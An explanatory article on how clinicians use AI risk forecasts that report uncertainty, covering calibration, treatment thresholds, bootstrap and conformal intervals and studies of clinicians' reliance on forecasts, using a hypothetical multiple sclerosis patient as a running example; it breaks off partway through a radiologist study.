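# How clinicians use AI risk forecasts that state their uncertainty

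## Risk forecasts and the decisions they inform

A risk forecast is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient will have a stated outcome within a stated time. Doctors already use simple ones. In the UK, a general practitioner can use QRISK3 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease before discussing statins with them. Machine-learning models now produce similar estimates for diseases with a less predictable course, and some also state how uncertain the estimate is. Whether patients benefit depends partly on how accurate the forecasts are and partly on what clinicians do after reading them.

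A hypothetical 34-year-old woman has early multiple sclerosis (MS), a chronic autoimmune disease of the central nervous system whose course varies widely between patients. She was diagnosed two years ago, has mild disability and takes no disease-modifying therapy, which aims to slow or change the course of the disease rather than only relieve symptoms. A model estimates a 30% risk that her disability will progress within two years if she stays untreated. Her neurologist has to decide whether to start therapy, when to see her next, and whether to offer her a place in a clinical trial that needs participants likely to get worse. The 30% bears on each decision differently. Therapy makes sense only if it would lower the risk enough to outweigh its side effects. The date of the next visit depends on when in the two years any worsening would show. For the trial, it may be enough to know that her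 risk is higher than that of other candidates.

### What a prognostic model takes in and puts out

A prognostic model uses what doctors know about a patient now to estimate the probability of a later outcome. It may be a regression equation or a neural network, and it is built from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. De Brouwer, Becker and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Machine-learning-based prediction of disability progression in multiple sclerosis*, using records from MSBase, an international registry. They cut each patient's history at a clinic visit and used the part before the cut as input: age, sex, type of MS, relapses, treatments, and repeated scores on the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS), which runs from 0 for a normal examination to 10 for death from MS. They left out brain scans because lesion counts existed for fewer than 1.7% of the cases.

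The models estimated the probability of confirmed disability progression two years after the cut. For a patient with an EDSS of 2, progression meant a rise of at least one point that persisted in later measurements over at least six months. Many visits can serve as a cut, so 26,246 patients yielded 283,115 episodes for training and testing. The team trained the models on patients from some clinics and tested them on patients from others. The models require at least three EDSS scores from the preceding three years and three months, so they cannot produce a forecast for a newly diagnosed patient. The example patient would qualify if she has kept her appointments.

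*Predicting disease progression in multiple sclerosis with clinically accessible information and technology* (Fuchs, Schoonheim and colleagues, 2026) extends a simple score that a clinician can work out in about 30 seconds from disease duration, age, age at onset and the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS). The team applied it to 34,510 people with relapsing–remitting MS, the form in which attacks alternate with recovery. Neurologists judged that 3.1% of the lowest-risk group, 33.4% of the highest-risk group and 9.8% of the whole sample had moved on to secondary progressive MS within five years. When the team replaced the neurologists' judgement with a fixed rule based on EDSS scores, 21.0% of the patients with enough data had progressed. A "30% risk of progression" therefore means little without a definition of progression and a time frame.

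Most models give the risk as a single figure, called a point estimate. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that models should also give an uncertainty interval, a range of plausible values for the risk.

A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now, whereas a prognostic model estimates the probability of a future outcome. A test can often settle a diagnosis. For example, a pathologist can examine an ovarian tumour soon after the surgeon removes it. Nobody can check the MS patient's forecast for two years, and even then, whether or not she has progressed, the outcome will neither confirm nor refute the 30% estimate. This difference matters because much of the evidence on how clinicians use AI concerns diagnosis.

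Predicting a treatment's effect requires estimating two risks for the same patient, one with the treatment and one without, but only one of the two outcomes can be observed. A high risk does not guarantee a large benefit. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* (2026) describes an analysis of ten randomised trials of the cancer drug atezolizumab. In most of the trials, a patient's forecast risk did not reliably predict how well the drug worked.

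The MS data show how easily a risk forecast can be confused with an estimate of treatment benefit. In the highest-risk group of Fuchs and colleagues, 40.6% of patients who spent most of the five years on low-efficacy drugs progressed, against 15.2% of those on high-efficacy drugs. This gap is not a reliable measure of the stronger drugs' benefit, because nobody randomised the patients. The team matched them on age, sex, disease duration and EDSS, but doctors choose drugs for other reasons too. The grouping also relied on treatment that patients received after the starting point, which no one could know on the day of the forecast. When the team grouped patients by the drug they were taking at the start, the rates were closer, at 35.5% and 25.4%.

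### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the outcome. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Random guessing gives a c-statistic of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

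The invented figures below apply three models to the same 300 patients, 100 in each row.

| Patients' history | Progressed within two years | Model A forecast | Model B forecast | Model C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 of 100 | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| Moderate | 30 of 100 | 30% | 15% | 33% |
| Severe | 60 of 100 | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| **c-statistic** | | **0.75** | **0.75** | **0.50** |

Model A is calibrated. Model B halves each of Model A's risks, which keeps the patients in the same order, so its c-statistic is the same. But of every 100 patients to whom Model B gives a 30% risk, 60 progress. Model C gives every patient the average risk. It is calibrated, because 100 of the 300 patients progressed, but it does not separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The example patient belongs in the middle row, so Model A gives her 30% and Model B gives her 15%.

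Real models go wrong in the same way as Model B, though less neatly. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It had a high AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women, but there were 23% more cancers than its forecasts implied. They note that one could divide every ADNEX risk by 100 without changing the AUROC, even though no woman would then seem to need advanced surgery. Models can also err in the other direction. *External validation and refinement of the Psychosis Polyrisk Score* (2026) reports a c-statistic of 0.777 for a score that systematically overestimated risk in new patients. Recalibration, which rescales the risks to match what happened, largely corrected this.

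Researchers report discrimination far more often than calibration, including in studies of multiple sclerosis (MS). *Relapse prediction and individualized treatment-effect modeling in relapsing multiple sclerosis* (Budil, Rožánek and Petrová, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of relapse and related outcomes. Only three gave a calibration slope, a standard check on whether forecasts are too extreme or not extreme enough. The most impressive results came from some of the weakest tests, including a study that reported 98% accuracy using records from 84 patients, with no calibration figures and no independent validation. The larger studies with more open validation mostly reported moderate discrimination, and the AUROC of 0.71 for the models of De Brouwer and colleagues is typical.

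### The treatment threshold

The standard method for deciding how high a risk must be to justify treatment comes from two physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out its logic. Let p be the probability that an untreated patient will have the outcome, B the net benefit of treating someone who would have it, and H the net harm of treating someone who would not. Both B and H are differences between treating and not treating, measured in whatever common unit of value the patient and doctor can agree on.

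Treatment brings B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p, so its expected gain is

p × B − (1 − p) × H.

The gain is positive when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule: treat if

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, the risk above which the expected benefit of treating exceeds the expected harm. Suppose the benefit of treating someone who would progress is four times the harm of treating someone who would not, so that B = 4 and H = 1. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The example patient's risk of 30% is above it, so her neurologist should treat her. Among 100 patients like her, 30 would gain 4 units each and 70 would lose 1 unit each, for a net gain of 50 units.

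With Model B, the neurologist would see a risk of 15% and not treat, and those 100 patients would forgo the 50 units. Model B's c-statistic would not reveal the problem. Calibration matters so much for the decision to treat because the forecast risk is compared with a fixed threshold. For MS, De Brouwer and colleagues report very good calibration for risks up to 30%, based on a plot from one of their five data splits. Across all five, the gap between forecast and observed frequency averaged about seven percentage points. That average covers all patients and may not hold at 30%, but a gap of that size is most of the ten points by which the example patient's risk exceeds her threshold.

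The threshold is a value judgment that data about outcomes cannot settle. A clinician who sets it at 20% accepts up to four unneeded treatments for each needed one. Van Calster and colleagues describe clinicians from different countries setting thresholds from 5% to 40% for advanced ovarian surgery. If MS specialists differed as much, some would treat the example patient and others would not, even if they all agreed about her risk.

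Pauker and Kassirer designed the rule for doctors unsure whether a patient has a disease, such as whether a sore throat is a streptococcal infection. The MS patient's diagnosis is certain and only her future is in doubt. For such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a threshold that depends explicitly on how much treatment reduces the risk. In the simple rule, B has to account for that reduction, including the chance that the drug fails.

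### Reliance and how researchers study it

Over-reliance is following an AI output when it is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to do this. Under-reliance is giving an AI output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Appropriate reliance is giving it the weight its accuracy warrants, which sometimes means setting it aside.

A neurologist who accepts Model B's 15% and leaves the patient untreated is over-relying on the model. One who sees Model A's 30% but sticks with a hunch of 10% is under-relying, if the model has a better record than the neurologist's hunches. A neurologist who accepts the 30% but does not treat, because the patient dreads the side effects and her threshold for treatment is 40%, is doing neither. If an experiment records only the final decision, researchers cannot tell this neurologist from the one who stuck with the hunch. They also need to ask clinicians for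 their own estimates of the risk, ideally before and after the forecast appears.

Much of what researchers know about clinicians' reliance on forecasts comes from vignette studies, experiments in which clinicians make decisions about written cases rather than real patients. Researchers can give every participant the same case and randomly assign who sees a forecast, so they can attribute differences between the groups' answers to the forecast. They can also include a deliberately wrong forecast and see who follows it, which no ethics committee would allow if a real patient's treatment depended on the result.

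Vignette studies record what clinicians say they would do, and it is hard to tell how closely this matches what they do in practice. No patient is there to object or to ask what a 30% risk means, and no one is harmed by a wrong answer. Many neurologists who were unsure would order another scan or wait three months, but the vignette may not offer those options. The researchers also set how often the forecast is wrong. If it is wrong in half the cases, the study can show that clinicians can follow bad advice, but not how often they would do so with a much more accurate tool. Vignettes also cannot show whether patients end up better off.

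A trial in practice assigns real patients, or whole clinics, to care with or without the forecast, then records what doctors did and what happened to the patients. Such a trial would be slow for MS, since an outcome defined over two years takes more than two years to collect. It would also give limited insight into why clinicians acted as they did, and would include only the errors that the model happened to make.

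Nobody had run such a trial of an MS prognostic model when De Brouwer and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, and few models were ready for one. *Prognostic models in multiple sclerosis* (Havla, Reeve and colleagues, 2024) summarised a review of 75 models. None was in routine use. Twelve had been tested on outside patients, but none by independent researchers. *Prospective study validating a multidimensional treatment decision score* (Bayas, Mansmann and colleagues, 2024) follows untreated people with early disease, who more closely resemble the example patient, but it tests the score rather than how doctors use it. In September 2026 Budil and colleagues still listed evaluation within clinical workflows among the field's needs.

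*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that forecasts death in hospital for neurocritical care patients, with acceptable calibration overall. At the cut-off the researchers examined, nearly 70% of the patients the model classed as high risk survived to discharge. A doctor who took "high risk" to mean "beyond help" might stop treatment too early, and the researchers warn against using the cut-off that way. Only a study on the wards could establish how often doctors would make this mistake.

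## How uncertainty is measured for a single patient

The example patient's forecast could give a 30% risk of progression within two years, with an uncertainty interval of 17% to 43%. Other software might give a range for her brain volume two years from now, or a list of the types of MS that fit her records. Developers call all of these the uncertainty of a prediction, but they concern different things, and a neurologist who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion.

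### Three things called uncertainty

An interval around a predicted risk describes uncertainty about the probability itself. Riley and colleagues give the example of CRASH, an online tool for patients with traumatic brain injury. It estimates that a hypothetical 54-year-old has a 59% risk of death or severe disability by six months, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. Roughly, this means that a tool built from a different sample of similar patients would probably have given this patient a risk in that range.

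A patient's outcome can remain uncertain even when the interval around her risk is narrow. Even if the neurologist knew that the example patient's risk was exactly 30%, nobody could say whether she would be among the 30 in every 100 who progress. This kind of interval is also hard to check, because doctors cannot work out her true risk from her outcome.

An interval for a future measurement can be checked once that measurement is taken. Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, forecast the volumes of the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and the brain's ventricles, which grow. They put a band around each patient's forecast, and for 90% of patients the band should contain the volumes at all later scans. Such a band has to allow for differences between patients and noise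 in the scans, as well as flaws in the model, so more training data can narrow it only so far. The band is a range for brain volume, not for the risk of dementia, so a patient whose scans all fall inside it may or may not develop dementia.

A set of possible labels expresses uncertainty in classification, such as deciding which type of MS a patient has. If the model cannot separate two types at the chosen level of confidence, the set contains both. At 95% confidence, the set should contain the correct label in about 95% of cases, but a set of two does not show which label is more likely. Label sets work better for questions that already have an answer than for forecasts. If the labels were "will progress" and "will not progress", a patient with a 30% risk would usually get both at 90% confidence because neither outcome is unlikely enough to rule out, so the 30% estimate would be more useful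 to her neurologist.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

No model can remove all uncertainty, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, separate this randomness from the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the best model. Limited data adds to this second kind of uncertainty, since a different sample of patients would have produced a somewhat different model. Modelling choices add to it too. One team might use regression and another a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the two teams might also handle the predictors differently. Finally, the model may be applied to patients or measurements unlike those in its training data. For example, an MS clinic might see patients earlier in the disease, or diagnose progression by a different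 rule.

To find out how much these sources matter, the team estimated the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They had the records of 1,122 patients who had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, and set aside 100 as a fixed test group. They used the rest to generate synthetic patients, so that they could draw training samples larger than the real dataset. They tested 594 combinations of 33 modelling approaches, six ways of defining measurements and handling missing values, and three hospitals as the source of the training data (Leuven, Rome and Malmö). They trained a model for each combination on each of 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 models, and then repeated this with larger samples.

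The table gives the averages for the 100 test patients. The spread is the width, in percentage points, of the range that holds the middle 95% of one patient's estimates. Disagreement is the share of models that differ from the majority on whether a patient's risk is above or below a 10% threshold for surgery.

| Patients in each training sample | Spread from sampling alone | Spread from all sources | Disagreement from sampling alone | Disagreement from all sources |
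|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

More training data almost eliminated the uncertainty from sampling but did little to reduce uncertainty from other sources. Even with 10,000 patients in each training sample, one patient's risk estimates covered nearly the whole scale from 0% to 100%. This spread was not visible in the models' discrimination, since the average AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row.

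The 39 points should not be applied to MS. Malignancy was common among these patients, at 37%, and predicted risks can vary more for a common outcome than for a rare one. Some of the models were also poor. Even with the largest samples, AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models had no clinical utility at the 10% threshold. A hospital that tested models on its own patients would reject some of these, so the predictions of the models it might adopt probably vary less. On the other hand, all 59,400 models used the same six predictors, and they discriminated far better than MS models do. Barreñada and colleagues think their study, on balance, understates the full uncertainty.

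Two models can give the same patient different risks without either being wrong, because a risk is the frequency of an outcome in a group of similar patients, and any patient belongs to many such groups. The invented Models A and C are both calibrated, yet a patient with a mild history gets 10% from Model A, which uses her history, and 33% from Model C, which does not. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Barreñada and colleagues conclude from it that a truly individual risk does not exist. Two models can do equal good across a population yet lead to different treatment decisions for a particular patient. Barreñada and colleagues consider the benefit across the population reason enough to use a model, but they think doctors should be cautious when they discuss its estimate with one patient.

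### Bootstrap intervals

Developers usually have one dataset and one model. The bootstrap is a way of estimating how much the model's forecasts would change if they had drawn a different sample of patients:

1. Draw patients at random from the original data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
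2. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step that produced the original model, including the selection of predictors.
3. Use the new model to estimate the patient's risk.
4. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the estimates.

Riley and colleagues did this 10,000 times for each of two models that estimate the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. One model was built with data from 40,830 patients and the other with data from a random 500 of them. The team applied both to the same five people. The model built from 500 patients gave one person a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%, which is too wide to guide a decision. The intervals from the model built on the full data were much narrower.

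Checks on a whole population can miss this instability. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* describes models built with data from 456 people. The models' calibration curves looked fairly stable, but the intervals for some individuals ran from about 0% to 100%.

A bootstrap interval reflects the limits of the dataset and little else. Every resample contains the same hospitals and definitions, and developers normally keep to one modelling approach, so the interval would miss most of the 39 points in the ovarian study. A narrow interval also does not mean that a forecast is calibrated. Model B could be developed on data from a million patients and have a very narrow interval around the example patient's 15%, even though the true frequency among patients like her is 30%.

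Testing calibration on new patients can expose that kind of error, and researchers can put an interval around the observed frequency at each level of forecast risk. Riley and colleagues show such a test for a model of breast cancer recurrence within five years. Among patients with a forecast of 20%, the interval for the actual risk was about 25% to 45%, entirely above the forecast. This could be chance, or the model may underestimate risk in the new population. But the interval is the same for everyone with a 20% forecast, however much they differ in other ways.

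### Effective sample size

Forecasts are less certain for patients with unusual characteristics, because the training data contain few people like them. *Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) measures this uncertainty by how many patients with exactly the same characteristics researchers would have to observe to estimate the risk as precisely as the model does.

If n patients all have a risk p, the share of them who have the outcome varies from sample to sample with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Let V be the variance of the model's forecast. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

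n = p(1 − p) / V.

For the example patient, p is 0.30 and the interval runs from 17% to 43%, 13 points on either side of the forecast. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the standard error is about 6.6 points and V is about 0.0044. The effective sample size is then 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.0044, or about 48. Her neurologist could tell her that the forecast is about as precise as if doctors had followed 48 patients just like her, even if the model was built from thousands of records.

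The effective sample size for a patient can be much smaller than the number of patients in the data. Thomassen and colleagues fitted simple models to data on 1,214 heart attack patients, of whom 28 had arrived at hospital in shock. In a model that used age and shock, the effective sample size for those 28 patients was between 25 and 28. With logistic regression, the usual method for a yes-or-no outcome, it ranged from 22 to 56.

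Effective sample size becomes misleading when the risk is close to 0% or 100%. Some young heart attack patients had effective sample sizes above 1,214 because the model estimated their risk of death to be so close to zero that the estimate could hardly vary. The calculation also assumes the model is correct, so like the bootstrap it leaves out uncertainty from modelling choices and differences between populations. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that, as a first step, a system could withhold forecasts with an effective sample size below 10, though this would still miss those other sources of uncertainty.

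### What an interval adds to the treatment threshold

The example patient's interval of 17% to 43% includes her treatment threshold of 20%, but the forecast can still support a decision under the threshold rule. If the neurologist has to decide today, the width of the interval makes no difference. The expected gain from treating is a straight-line function of the risk, so averaging the gain over all the plausible risks gives the same result as calculating it from their mean. With a mean of 30%, treating 100 patients like her still gains 50 units, whether the interval is 17% to 43% or 29% to 31%.

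The width of the interval does matter if she can wait. With the wide interval, a further scan or another EDSS score could plausibly move the estimate below 20%, so it may be worth getting one before starting a drug with serious side effects. There is less reason to delay with the narrow interval. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of the distribution of plausible risks lies on each side of the threshold. A split of 60% to 40%, for example, might prompt doctors to gather more information.

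Accounting for uncertainty can also change the point estimate. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives 5.1%. But the distribution of plausible values is skewed, with a long tail of high risks, and its mean is 4.7%, so by that estimate he would not choose a biopsy. Such reversals are most likely when the forecast is close to the threshold and the distribution is heavily skewed.

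### Conformal prediction

The bootstrap measures how much a model's forecasts vary. Conformal prediction instead uses the model's errors on held-out patients, whose records were not used to train it. Suppose a model forecasts brain volume two years ahead, and its developers have 99 held-out patients whose later volume they know. They want an interval with 90% coverage.

1. They forecast the volume of each of the 99 patients and record the size of the error, ignoring its direction.
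2. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. They multiply the number of patients plus one by the coverage they want, rounding up if necessary: 100 × 0.9 = 90. The margin is therefore the 90th smallest error. Say it is 20 ml.
4. For a new patient with a forecast of 1,150 ml, they add and subtract the margin, which gives an interval of 1,130 to 1,170 ml.

The new patient's error, once known, will join the other 99. If she comes from the same population, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the margin, so the interval has a 90% chance of containing her volume. This holds even if the model is bad or its errors do not follow a bell curve. A bad model makes large errors, so its intervals are wide, but their coverage is still 90%.

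In this basic version, every patient gets the same margin. Tassopoulou and colleagues let the margin vary by dividing each error by the model's estimate of that prediction's uncertainty. To handle patients who came for scans at irregular times, they took each held-out patient's largest scaled error across all visits and ranked patients by that figure, so the resulting band covers a patient's whole series of scans.

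The method was tested with five forecasting models and data from 2,200 people. With the models' own uncertainty estimates, three models fell short of 90% coverage, and the other two exceeded it with bands wider than necessary. After the conformal adjustment, all five reached the target. The bands widened as the forecast reached further into the future.

The guarantee holds only if the new patient is like the held-out ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Tassopoulou and colleagues warn that coverage may fail at a new site with different scanners or a different mix of patients. A hospital that buys a conformal tool built elsewhere would need to check its coverage on local patients, and perhaps recalculate the margin from the tool's errors on those patients.

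### When average coverage hides a subgroup

Even in the right population, 90% coverage is an average across patients. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have a common form of a disease and 100 have a rarer, less predictable form. If the intervals contain the true value for 837 of the first group (93%) and 63 of the second (63%), overall coverage is 90%. Doctors who see only the overall figure would trust the intervals equally for both groups.

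No method can guarantee coverage for every individual profile without assumptions about how the data are distributed, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). But developers can aim for coverage within groups they choose in advance. They calculate a separate margin for each group from its held-out patients, so a group with larger errors gets wider intervals.

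Tassopoulou and colleagues compared the two approaches. Population-wide bands missed the 90% target in several groups, including people with mild cognitive impairment and those with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Group-specific bands met the target in every group they tested.

Group-specific margins need enough patients in each group, though. With only nine held-out patients, a margin as large as their largest error gives at most 90% coverage, because a tenth patient has a one-in-ten chance of a larger error. For 95% coverage, a group needs at least 19 held-out patients. With fewer, the strict version of the method returns an infinitely wide interval, which always contains the true value but is of no use to a clinician.

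Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found both problems in forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers and cognitive scores for about 1,060 people in two research cohorts. They report in their summary that population-wide bands under-covered high-risk subgroups in 57 of 68 checks. But in their detailed results, the failure rate was 44% for population-wide bands and 71% for group-specific ones, so the 57 probably includes checks where either kind of band failed. Coverage fell short mainly among patients with high genetic risk or severe disease, by an average of about six percentage points. The average shortfall was zero across groups defined by sex, age, education or race, although some of these groups did worse.

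In one cohort, the bands were meant to cover 95% of visits. Among patients with the most severe dementia scores, population-wide bands covered 35 of 40 test visits, and group-specific bands, calculated from very few patients, covered only 29. Zhong and colleagues then trained the model in ten rounds, holding out different patients each time, and pooled the errors from all the rounds. With more errors to rank, the group-specific bands covered 38 of the 40 visits, though they were considerably wider. Forty visits is a small sample, but the results fit the theory that a population-wide margin is too narrow for a group with unusually large errors, however much data there is, and that a separate margin fails when the group is too small.

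Choosing the groups is still difficult. The example patient is a woman under 40, untreated and recently diagnosed. Coverage of 90% among women and 90% among untreated patients does not guarantee 90% among untreated women, and each added characteristic leaves fewer held-out patients for calculating a margin. Zhong and colleagues had this problem with people who had both an APOE4 variant and a severe dementia score. They had only about 12 held-out visits for this group, and coverage stayed near 91%, below the 95% target, even after pooling.

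### Label sets in the Swedish MS registry

Parakkal Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, applied the method to a model that classifies a patient's MS at each hospital visit as relapsing–remitting or secondary progressive. Neurologists usually recognise the change to secondary progressive disease in retrospect, about three years late on average, and most current drugs have little effect after it.

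The data came from a national registry of 22,748 patients and 197,227 visits. After excluding unsuitable records, the team trained a random forest on about 10,000 patients, used another 720 for the conformal step and tested the result on 3,595 more (28,323 visits). For each label, the method compares a new visit with held-out visits that carry that label and calculates the share that look at least as unusual as the new one. At 93% confidence, the prediction set includes every label for which this share is at least 7%, so it can contain one label, both or neither. An empty set means the visit resembles neither type, which can be a sign that the patient is unlike those in the training data. The team calibrated each label separately so that a low error rate for one type could not offset a high rate for the other.

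| Confidence | One label, correct | One label, wrong | Both labels | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 92.1% | 7.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 95% | 89.9% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 99% | 81.0% | 1.3% | 17.7% | 0% |

A set with both labels always contains the right one, so it counts toward coverage, which was 92.7%, 94.9% and 98.7%, very close to the targets. The team focused on 93% because it produced the most correct single labels. At that setting, however, the method rarely marked a visit as uncertain. It returned both labels at only 150 visits and a single wrong label at 2,073. At 99% confidence there were 382 wrong labels, but the neurologist would have had to settle 5,001 visits without the model's help. Which setting is better depends on the harm from a wrong label compared with the burden of a closer look.

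More than half of the visits that the model wrongly labelled secondary progressive came from 118 patients, 3.3% of the test group. The model may meet its 93% confidence level on average across all visits and still be wrong at visit after visit for a patient like these. Some of these errors may be early detections. In most of the 118 patients, the signs of secondary progressive disease grew steadily stronger from visit to visit, and the diagnosis in the registry may have come late. In others, the model wrongly labelled lasting disability from a relapse as progression.

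The model classifies the present course of the disease and does not forecast a distant outcome. For the example patient, who has mild disability two years after diagnosis, it would almost certainly return "relapsing–remitting". Her neurologist could not tell from that label, even at 99% confidence, whether her risk of progression over the next two years is 10% or 50%. The team has not tested the model outside Sweden or on patients followed forward in time, so it is unclear whether 93% confidence would still mean about 93% coverage in another country's clinics.

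## How far clinicians move towards an AI forecast

Suppose the example patient's neurologist puts her risk of progression at 10% and then sees the model's forecast of 30%. The neurologist could keep the 10%, adopt the 30% or choose a number in between. The right answer depends on how accurate the model is and how much of its information the neurologist has already used. To measure under-reliance, researchers have to work out how far clinicians should move their estimates and how far short of that they fall.

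### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 20% is odds of 0.25. The rule is

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the frequency of the signal among patients who have the condition, divided by its frequency among patients who do not. For example, a test for urinary tract infection might be positive in 80% of infected patients (its sensitivity) and negative in 60% of uninfected ones (its specificity). The other 40% of uninfected patients test positive, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 80/40, or 2. The other 20% of infected patients test negative, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20/60, or 1/3.

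A doctor who thinks an infection is 50% likely starts with odds of 1. A positive result raises the odds to 2, or 67%, and a negative result lowers them to 1/3, or 25%. The negative result should change the doctor's estimate more, by 25 percentage points rather than 17, because this test misses few infections but gives many false alarms.

A risk forecast also has a likelihood ratio, which is the odds it implies divided by the odds for the average patient. In the invented group of 300 MS patients, 100 progressed, so the average odds are 0.5. Model A's forecast of 60% for a patient with a severe history implies odds of 1.5, so its likelihood ratio is 3. But a neurologist should multiply their own odds by 3 only if the forecast rests on information that is new to them. If they have read the same history and also arrived at 60%, the forecast adds nothing and their estimate should stay at 60%.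 Multiplying would wrongly raise their odds to 4.5, or 82%.

The neurologist may also have information that the model was not given. The models of De Brouwer and colleagues used no brain scans, so a neurologist who has just seen several new lesions on a scan has reason to estimate a higher risk than the forecast. A gap between a clinician's estimate and the model's is therefore not in itself a sign of under-reliance.

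### The Danish dipstick experiment

In *AI adoption by human experts* (2026), Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich tested whether physicians give an AI tool the weight that its accuracy warrants. In late 2025 they surveyed 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. Each physician read six cases of women aged 22 to 35 with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each case, the physicians estimated the probability of infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They answered both questions again after seeing a test result that the researchers had randomly made positive or negative.

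For 193 of the physicians, the result came from a dipstick, a urine test they use routinely. For the other 179, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that uses patients' records to predict laboratory culture results. The researchers told both groups that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so by Bayes' rule both groups should have revised their estimates by the same amount.

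Physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. Much of this gap came from physicians who largely ignored the AI. In the AI group, 34% of physicians changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

The researchers also estimated how much weight physicians gave to each kind of result. The table shows those weights as probabilities for a physician whose initial estimate is 50%.

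| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick, all physicians | 68% | 23% |
| AI tool, all physicians | 65% | 35% |
| AI tool, excluding those who largely ignored it | 71% | 30% |

Physicians changed their estimates by close to the benchmark amount after both positive and negative dipstick results. With the AI tool, they changed them by about the benchmark amount after a positive result but by much less than the benchmark after a negative one. This was true even of the physicians who used the tool.

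The same pattern appeared in physicians' treatment choices. When they had planned to prescribe antibiotics, they dropped the plan in 40% of cases after a negative dipstick result and in about 25% after a negative AI result. Across all cases with a negative result, they prescribed antibiotics in 14% after a dipstick and about 18% after the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. After positive results, their choices did not clearly differ between the dipstick and the AI. The patients were invented and had no true infection status, so the prescriptions cannot be judged right or wrong.

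Huang and colleagues think physicians responded weakly to negative AI results because of their training. Medical students learn that a negative result on a sensitive test helps to rule a disease out, and Danish doctors learn to apply this to the dipstick. They have no such rule for a new AI tool, and they did not work one out from the sensitivity and specificity figures alone. The researchers think fear of missing an infection is an unlikely explanation, because physicians moved almost equally far in odds after positive and negative AI results, as if both were equally informative. That argument is not decisive, since moderate caution could produce the same numbers.

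Some of the shortfall may also have been reasonable, because the AI tool drew on each patient's diagnoses and prescriptions, and the written cases already mentioned some of these. A physician who suspected that the forecast partly repeated the case description had grounds to adjust their estimate less than after a dipstick test, though hardly adjusting it at all would be harder to justify.

In another part of the experiment, physicians moved too far. They saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and the two always agreed. The researchers told some physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, and others that it had not. The first group should have moved about seven points less than the second, but both moved by nearly the same amount. In mild cases with a positive AI result, physicians prescribed antibiotics 8% of the time before seeing the redundant dipstick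 result and about twice as often after seeing it.

All of this evidence comes from physicians using a tool that was new to them. It gave a yes-or-no result for a condition that a laboratory can confirm within days. By contrast, an MS forecast is a percentage, and the neurologist has to wait two years for any feedback.

### Radiologists and shared evidence

Radiologists have worked with AI outputs that look more like risk forecasts. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, latest version 2026, first posted 2023), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They gave the probability that each abnormality was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They did this with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the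 combined opinion of five chest specialists, since most of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

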